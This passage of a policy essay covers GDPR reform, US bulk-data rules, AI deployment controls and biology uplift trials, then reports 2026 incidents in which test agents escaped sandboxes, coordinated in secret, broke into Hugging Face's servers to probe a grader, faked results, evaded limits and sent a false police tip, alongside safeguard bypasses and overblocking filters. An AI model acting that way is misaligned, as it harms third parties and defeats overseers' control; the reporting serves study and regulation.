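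The Italian case suggests that controlling data and controlling deployment are harder to separate in law than in theory. The regulator's complaint was about data, but its real power was to keep the product from Italian users until the company changed it.

### Privacy as a right

All of these studies measure the GDPR's downsides. Apps, stored data and lines of code are easy to count, but nobody knows how many people the law saved from blackmail, discrimination or exposure. A study that finds a 26% fall in stored data doesn't measure how much of that data would have leaked or done harm. These studies therefore can't show that the law does more harm than good.

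Defenders of privacy law would add that this is the wrong test. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists the protection of personal data as a separate right, and people don't usually ask whether the benefits of keeping letters secret outweigh the drawbacks. On this view, a company that reads someone's messages without good reason wrongs them even if no further harm follows. This is a good answer to anyone who would scrap data protection because it does little against persuasion. It is less convincing as a defence of every rule in the GDPR, since a rule can protect a right badly, and a cheaper rule that protects people equally well is better.

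### Changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the GDPR and other digital laws. Some critics think the reform is too timid. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that regulators have stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything" and will read any new exemptions narrowly unless the EU also reforms enforcement.

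Digital rights groups objected to the package from the other side. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data and to confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, an early compromise among the member states dropped the narrower definition and the changes to the rules on automated decisions. EDRi still wanted the EU to reject the whole package.

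The member states agreed on their position in the Council on October 21, 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that they would keep the current definition of personal data and make it easier to train AI. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls the AI provisions "digital expropriation" and a source of "massive loopholes". Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, likewise describes the position as opening personal data to AI training at the expense of privacy.

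The changes are not yet law. The European Parliament has an equal say, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS in *Data Privacy Ranking*. Negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission come next, so the existing GDPR still applied in December 2026. But negotiators reached a provisional deal in May on the separate part of the package that amends the EU's AI law.

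The persuasion experiments suggest that easier access to personal data for training would do little to make AI more manipulative, except perhaps in the case of chat logs. The stronger objection to easier access is that if a company may train on personal data first and answer complaints later, it will often be unable to remove what the model has learned by the time people complain.

### American limits on bulk data

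The US government has treated some personal data as a matter of national security. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to companies and people with close ties to them. It applies above set quantities, which are lower for more sensitive data:

- genetic sequences of more than 100 people
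- precise locations of more than 1,000 devices
- health or financial records of more than 10,000 people

The rule bans the sale of such data outright. It allows some other dealings, such as hiring a Chinese contractor who would have access to the data, if the company meets security requirements. Removing names or encrypting the data doesn't exempt it, because a foreign intelligence service might be able to reverse either step. The rule's examples also cover a chatbot that can reproduce sensitive records from its training data, so selling access to the model can count as selling the data. A separate 2024 law bars data brokers from selling any amount of Americans' sensitive data to companies controlled by these rivals, but it covers only China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

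These rules fit part of Harari's fear better than the GDPR does, because he worried about governments that pool everything they know about people. But they give individuals no rights over their data and don't stop an American company from collecting as much of it as before. They also can't recover data that has already left the country. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen the personnel records of more than 20 million people, including what applicants for security clearances had said about their debts, drug use and mental health.

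## Trials and observations of deployment controls

Deployment controls restrict only a model's use and leave it as capable as its developer could make it, whereas limits on research and data take effect before the model is finished. Nobody has compared companies that restricted a dangerous model with similar companies that released one freely. The evidence consists of a laboratory trial that measured how much AI helps beginners in biology, and the record, mostly from 2026, of what happened when companies held models back.

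### From testing to withdrawal

A developer's first control is to test the model before release. In biology, companies long relied on sets of exam questions, since a model that scored below human experts was probably not much help to an attacker. A co-author of the laboratory trial writes in a METR post (2026) that models now beat experts on most of these tests, so a score can no longer rule out danger. Trials with people are more informative, but they take months, and companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The post proposes running a large trial about twice a year to check how informative the quick tests are. This schedule works only if a company can tighten its controls after a bad result, so it doesn't suit open-weight models.

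In a staged release, a company opens a model to a small group, monitors how they use it, and then admits more users. Managed access adds a check on each user's identity and purpose. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes how the company combined managed access with safeguards in late 2026. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it.

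Some safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, are part of the model. Others are separate filters, which are smaller AI systems that check each request and answer and can stop the exchange. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. When a filter blocked a request to Fable 5, an older and weaker model answered instead. No safeguard stops every misuse, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to build one that does.

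Monitoring looks for patterns that a filter misses because it checks one conversation at a time. A single question about an old flaw in web servers means little, but an account that asks about the same flaw in the servers of two hundred hospitals deserves a closer look. The company can then suspend the account or, as a last resort, withdraw the model. These measures do not apply to open-weight models, whose developers have to rely mainly on filtering the training data. Most of the measures also do not cover models still inside the company, where some of the worst incidents of 2026 began.

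### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A dangerous biological design is only text until someone makes it, and most laboratories buy their synthetic DNA from specialist companies. These sellers can apply a control that doesn't depend on the AI model by comparing each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If nothing matches, good practice is to check that the customer belongs to a real institution. If something matches, sellers often ask for documents about the institution and signed approval from its biosafety officer, according to *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026).

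Screening works the same way whether the customer designed the sequence with a closed model, a downloaded one or no AI at all. It also relies on a physical product from a limited number of suppliers, much like the research restrictions that worked in the past. But one careless seller weakens the whole system, because customers refused by the others can buy there, and this is a good argument for making screening compulsory.

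The quality of the software also limits how well the comparison works. In a study published in Science, researchers at Microsoft tested whether biological AI tools could disguise sequences from the screening. They judged that some of the study's data and tools could help an attacker, so they released those only to approved users.

### Tiers of access to biological AI tools

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. They propose that developers of biological AI tools check users roughly as DNA sellers check customers. The strictness of the checks would depend on how much the tool could help someone cause harm, and on whether users get the whole model or only send requests to the developer's servers.

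| Risk of the tool | Who may have the whole model | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, if they have a reason to need the tool | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 4, high | The same, if they have a specific project that requires it | The same, if they have a reason to need the tool |

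A model that predicts whether two proteins will bind to each other would be at level 1. A model trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses, and checked against new laboratory measurements of what their variants do, would be at level 4. To download that model, a scientist would need, for example, a grant for the project and a colleague who could confirm it. To use it on the developer's servers, the scientist would have to prove their identity and membership of the scientific community, but wouldn't need a particular project. The rules for servers are looser because the developer can monitor use there and keep the model's safeguards in place.

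The framework would change current practice most at level 2, which includes large general models of proteins or DNA that nobody has validated in experiments. Developers usually let anyone download these models, and under the framework they would at least have to ask users for a name and an institution. That is a small burden, comparable to the registration the flu database GISAID already requires.

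Carter and Butchello based the framework on interviews, six case studies and a workshop, and nobody has measured whether it would prevent misuse. It relies on developers to judge the risk of their own tools, which many lack the expertise to do. Identity checks are much better at keeping out strangers than insiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who could easily have proved a legitimate affiliation.

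### The novice laboratory trial

The value of controlling AI in biology depends on how much AI without controls would help a person do harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied this in the summer of 2025 with 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

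Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. They knew the goal of each task but had no instructions for reaching it. The three core tasks represented the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus (a harmless one used in gene therapy).

Five people with only the internet completed all three wet lab tasks (6.6%), compared with four people with AI (5.2%), a difference that was not significant. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that AI helped less than most of the surveyed experts had predicted. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and beginners couldn't recognize these mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

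Participants with AI still did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Of those with AI, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

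So few people finished the full sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion. If AI had doubled the odds of completing it, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The trial is good evidence that AI did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in 2025, but it can't rule out that AI doubled the small number who succeed.

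The trial doesn't show whether deployment controls work, because the researchers used models with their safety filters switched off. It measured how much there was for the filters to prevent, which was probably not much among beginners in mid-2025. Such a result goes out of date quickly. Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running, according to METR, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger than any in the study. The trial also cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so nobody can repeat it for every release.

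### Later evidence on uplift

AI helps beginners much more with written and coding tasks than with hands-on ones. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code about biology, including virology. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, often near or above that of human experts. The only exception was a set of long virology questions, on which novices did about as well with AI as without it. Beginners can evidently get good answers from a model and still fail in the lab, where success depends on skills such as keeping cells free of contamination.

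Trained biologists already have those skills, so good answers help them more. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plan was not fully workable. No laboratory trial seems to have tested experts, although they are the people AI would make dangerous first. The METR post predicts that such trials will be substantially harder to run. If uplift is greatest among experts, filters matter more than identity checks, because experts are the users most likely to pass those checks.

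### Models that companies held back

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019 was the first well-known staged release. The company published the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. It used the time to study misuse and ways of detecting text written by the model. Two graduate students published their own version of the full model in August, and after that, withholding OpenAI's version gave little protection. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean that the caution worked or that it was unnecessary. Most people who remember the episode now think the model was too weak to do much damage.

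In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would not sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had found serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave access to large technology companies, a bank and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before other developers had models as good. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

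The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated May 22, reports more than 10,000 serious flaws in the partners' own software. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model's help two versions before. Volunteers who maintain free software struggled more to keep up. They had fixed 75 of the about 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down.

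Most of the public waited nine weeks for a model of this class. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

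The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported getting past Fable 5's safeguards and getting it to identify some software flaws. Anthropic then found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws. Anthropic added a filter that stops the reported behaviour in over 99% of cases but also blocks more ordinary programming. Access returned on July 1, after 19 days. Fortune (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

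The episode shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model at once, but it is weak evidence that doing so prevents harm. Every legitimate user of Fable 5 lost access for 19 days, and if Anthropic's tests were right, attackers could have found the same flaws with other models throughout that time.

On June 26, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the Trump administration. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, links this to an executive order from earlier that month that allowed the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described developers' participation as voluntary. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

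### How much time a restricted release buys

A restricted release protects people until anyone can download a model with the same abilities. How long that takes depends on how far the restricted model is ahead of the best public model, and how far downloadable models are behind the best public model. Good estimates exist only for the second gap, and they vary with the test used.

Raschka's three-month lag is for the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was 93 days behind the frontier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability, and in October it put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten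 on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare for public tests, so these may make downloadable models look closer to the frontier than they are.

The table applies each estimate to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. The dates are based on the assumption that Mythos Preview was no better than the best public model, so they are the earliest dates to expect an equally capable model that anyone could download.

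| Estimate of the lag | Time bought | Earliest date of a downloadable equal |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | 93 days | July 9, 2026 |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months | Early August 2026 |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | October to early November 2026 |
| LessWrong post, secret tests | 8–10 months | December 2026 to February 2027 |

Since Mythos Preview was well ahead of public models in cybersecurity, the dates in the third row are probably too early, but they are not far off. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model scored higher in October than Claude Fable 5.1 on one index of general ability, and that the company promised to publish the weights by November 4, seven months after Anthropic's announcement.

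Seven months is long enough to repair a single flaw. The software industry's usual rule is that people who find a flaw keep the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a repair is ready. The serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to repair on average. Adding 45 days for users to install the repair gives a total of 59 days, which would normally be enough and is still less than Raschka's 93 days.

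In May, maintainers of free software still had 455 of the reported flaws to fix, and Anthropic had confirmed 827 more that it had not yet reported. If all 75 repairs had been made in the 45 days after the April announcement, fixing the remaining 1,282 flaws at that rate would take more than two years. Anthropic expected repairs to speed up and thought its count had missed some, but the rate would have to more than triple to clear the backlog in seven months. Adding people to write and check repairs would therefore give more protection than a few more weeks of secrecy.

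Security fixes can help attackers until users install them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 29 report that GLM 5.3 turned public Firefox fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. Restricting the strongest closed models does not address this risk.

A delay of a few months helps defenders less in biology than in software. The first COVID-19 vaccines took eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and an international coalition of vaccine funders hopes to cut that to 100 days for the next pandemic. Even then, a lag of 93 days would be slightly too short, and nobody can start on a vaccine for a virus that an attacker has not yet designed. Restricted access is therefore most useful where defenders can use the same model to find and remove the weakness, as they can in software. In biology, defenders have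 to use the delay to work on defences against many pathogens, such as DNA screening.

The lag is also a reason to end restrictions. Once anyone can download a model with a dangerous capability, blocking that capability in a hosted model stops only attackers who don't switch to the downloadable one, but still restricts legitimate users as much as before.

### What the controls cost

Dangerous requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would stop 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Better filters can block considerably fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about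 85%, and that users should notice the change most on everyday questions about health and education. For two months before the update, people who wanted help with their own laboratory results often got a worse answer than the model could have given.

Managed access burdens people whose credentials are hard to check. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy favour established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, especially in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than a program to review applications. But hosted tools can also widen access by letting laboratories use models on the developer's servers that their own computers couldn't run.

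Deployment controls also give companies a great deal of power. Anthropic decided which firms could look for flaws in their software first, and its launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. This choice was reasonable because billions of people use their products, but smaller competitors had to wait. A company can also use safeguards to protect itself from competition. According to Fortune (2026), researchers criticised Anthropic in June for using safeguards to limit Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling users. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the limits visible. Users could object only because they had found out, so a rule requiring companies to disclose every such limit would be worthwhile and impose little burden.

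Government approval shifts some of this power to the government without dispersing it. An administration that approves a company's customers one by one could favour its allies. The June directive also took effect before Anthropic had received a detailed written explanation. Bloomfield and colleagues want published criteria and a right of appeal for pathogen data, and both would be just as useful here.

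Monitoring collects data about people, which Harari wanted to limit. Anthropic keeps what customers write to its Mythos models for 30 days by default. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, finances and relationships, so a store of conversations is more revealing than most of the records that worried Harari in 2019. Hackenburg and colleagues also used this kind of data to train more persuasive models. Anthropic plans a system that would run the safety checks on data stored on the customer's own computers, which would suit large organisations better than individuals. For everyone else, the main protection is a short legal limit on storage and a legal ban on using the logs for anything but safety.

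## Incidents before release and the reach of the law

Filters, identity checks and staged release protect the public from models that a company has decided to offer. Relying on these measures assumes that little can go wrong before release. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that models under test had got into the computers of outside organisations. Regulators then had to work out whether laws written for products apply to a model that has not been sold.

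### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer on their own, and kept each in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to have no route to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents first got out on July 8. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also attacked one other service. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until July 19, three days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in, and told Hugging Face the next day.

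The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had begun looking for ways to cheat because OpenAI had accidentally given them impossible tasks.

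METR found that the agents attacked a real company mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, although early news reports said they wanted to steal the test answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the program would also read their records to see how they had got them, and they wanted to get past that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built one. Many of the agents took part in the attack after recognising that it went beyond their task.

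Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary of the same title that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. More than 7% of the records the team examined contained faked results, but all of these were small, easy-to-notice tests.

An internal research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which approved customers had been using since late June, accounted for about 5% of the activity. Neither model had the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, because the test was meant to measure the models' full abilities.

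The problems began well before this test. In May, agents in training runs were leaving each other messages, and by May 26 some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed. On June 27 a security alert led staff to another evaluation, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July OpenAI shut down a compromised internal service, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7, one day before the escape. The company now accepts that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

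An incident on July 19 also affected OpenAI itself. Five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026).

### Incidents at Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had compromised systems at three organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that after a wider search Anthropic counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

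Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left it connected, so these models did not have to break out to reach the internet. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs. This was a failure by people more than by the model, but it also shows that a model can do real damage while treating its environment as a simulation.

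Google disclosed a similar case in September. During a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies because it misidentified them as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

On October 9 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes incidents in a wider range of work. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that its owners had put behind a fee or an access code, and got around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier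 break-ins.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police website in July to send a false tip about an unsolved murder. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip, which described "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

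### Testing, internal use and public products

Most of these incidents happened during tests, but employees also use unreleased models for everyday work, and contractors may have access too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors who label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. These models included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell to the public. For about two weeks, the contractors could have used it without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the model's weights. This incident involved people misusing a model, unlike the one at Hugging Face, where the agents acted by themselves.

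Released products also cause accidents, but the law can then apply to a seller and a customer. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026) lists two such accidents. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live system and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. Two months later, an agent built with the OpenClaw software wrote and published an attack piece after a project rejected its code.

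A model can also be on sale while it is being tested. Haiku 4.5 had been public since 2025 when it sent the false tip. A model's release date therefore doesn't reliably show whether product safeguards cover a particular use of it.

### What case reports can show

The incidents show that harm can begin before release. The break-in at Hugging Face, which is unusually well documented, is enough to establish this. The incidents also show that the failure is not limited to one company.

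These incidents can't show how often such failures happen. Anthropic's figures work out at one affected organisation per 47,000 cybersecurity test runs, or one incident per 120 million transcripts in the later search. Neither rate is useful. A model in a properly closed sandbox can't attack anyone, so a useful rate would count only runs in which the model had a way out, and it would include incidents that nobody found. The EU's panel of scientific advisers fears that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

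Case reports are also weak evidence about prevention. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgement itself after the event, and its agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their investigation. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at one week in July, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they considered often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes every removal that mattered to its conclusions.

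METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the causes of the worst ones (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The aviation industry learned a great deal from investigating crashes this way, but airlines also needed to know how many flights had landed safely before they could say how dangerous flying was.

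### The research exemption in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, mainly regulates products. Its duties usually begin when a company places a model on the market or puts an AI system into service. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before then. The exclusion is meant to let researchers experiment without first meeting the requirements for a finished product.

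Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act therefore does not cover the summer's incidents. He told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He considers it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent has escaped from a test. This reading fits OpenAI's prototype most clearly, since the company never planned to sell it.

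One argument that the Act does reach models before release is that internal use can itself count as deployment. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, an agent that writes a company's software every day is no longer under test. The Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, give this some support, because they exempt a company's own model used for purely internal processes only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are unaffected.

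Apollo Research acknowledges that the position of general-purpose models is uncertain. The Act refers to placing such models on the market but not to putting them into service, the term that for AI systems includes a company's own use. This argument would also bring many of the milder incidents within the law but might leave out the most serious one, the break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened during a test.

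The European Commission relies more on what happened after the escape. An official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that it can act once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so the escape did affect the EU market. But Article 2(8) contains no rule about escapes, and a court may decide that lawmakers would have to add one.

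The Commission has also taken a broader position, telling Soares that companies must assess and reduce serious risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main pretraining run. This makes sense for a model that a company later sells, but it is harder to apply to a prototype that never goes on sale. The law might apply more easily to GPT-5.6 Sol if any of its early customers were in the EU.

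A very narrow research exemption would also do harm. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* summarises a paper by Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), who find the line between development and real-world testing unclear and think a restrictive reading could hold back legitimate research. A hospital testing a diagnostic model on its own records is far less dangerous than a thousand agents trained to find security flaws.

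### The Commission's powers and planned investigations

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, get access to a model and run its own evaluations. It can also order a company to correct a problem, restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

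In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office's first requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations of both companies may follow in December or be delayed until January. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and had not found that either had broken the law.

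One possible charge is that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. Another is failure to report an incident. Soares writes that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required when its models got out of a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository.

The power to take a model off the market is of little use if the model has not been released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut the model down and switched to another. He suggested that regulators could restrict models' internet access until the company fixes the problem. That would address the danger much more directly than a ban on sales.

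### The lawsuits against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate protection, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). That allegation does not obviously depend on whether the model was on sale, just as a builder's responsibility for a crane that falls on a neighbour's house hardly depends on whether the building was finished.

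OpenAI's own account will probably matter a great deal to the case. California can use the warnings of May and June to argue that the company should have expected trouble. OpenAI can answer that its staff had responded to those warnings, and that the agents then used a flaw nobody had known about. No court had decided the question by early December.

A legal non-profit had already sued OpenAI in San Francisco, claiming that the break-in violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls that suit completely without merit. The US Federal Trade Commission has also demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an Axios report.

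Lawsuits can address harm at any stage, but only after it has happened. They can compensate Hugging Face and make other companies more careful. They would be a poor remedy for an escape that caused a disaster, just as liability is a poor defence against an engineered pandemic.

### Where other laws and bills act

American states have gone further than the EU in passing laws that cover the internal use of AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those internal risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows the Californian law.

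These duties are mostly about disclosure. California's definition of a reportable incident fits the break-in poorly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, that can count without injury, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three of the proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has circulated its own proposal, which Politico published in October. The Next Web describes the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

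| Instrument | Stage at which it acts | Main measures | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing on the market or putting into service; the Commission claims a model's whole life | Risk assessment, incident reports, restrictions on sale, fines | Law; enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Internal use and release | Published safety plans, reports to the state | Law; in force since January 2026 |
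| New York's RAISE Act | Internal use and release | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | Law; takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluation of advanced models | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Proposed in Congress; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Just before release | Government approval of advanced models | Proposed in Congress; not law |
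| SAFE AI Act | Development onwards | Government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on growth in capabilities, liability for unintended actions | Discussion draft; not law |
| Anthropic's proposal | Evaluation of advanced models | Unlicensed evaluators; blocking only if a court accepts that catastrophe is imminent | Leaked company draft; under revision |

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would probably not have affected OpenAI's prototype, because the company would never have asked to release it. Anthropic's proposal would have been little help either. OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop a test in June, so a government lawyer could hardly have persuaded a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. The proposal would also override some state laws, while the three bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic has said that this wording was "not precise enough".

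The SAFE AI Act fits the events of July best. Under it, evaluators inside the company might have heard about the June alert, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as those Hugging Face suffered. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time at the present pace of AI. Evaluators would also need the authority to stop a test, since enough people at OpenAI already knew about the alert in June.

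### Controlling research or widening deployment

Some people concluded that AI research itself is moving too fast. After the incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. This was too confident, because lawyers disagree about whether the EU's main AI law applies to a test.

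A slowdown would give companies time to improve their sandboxes, but it would not deal with the models they already have. For example, a small model that had been on sale for months sent the false tip to the police. A government that banned tests of dangerous abilities would also lose the information it needs to decide which models are safe to release.

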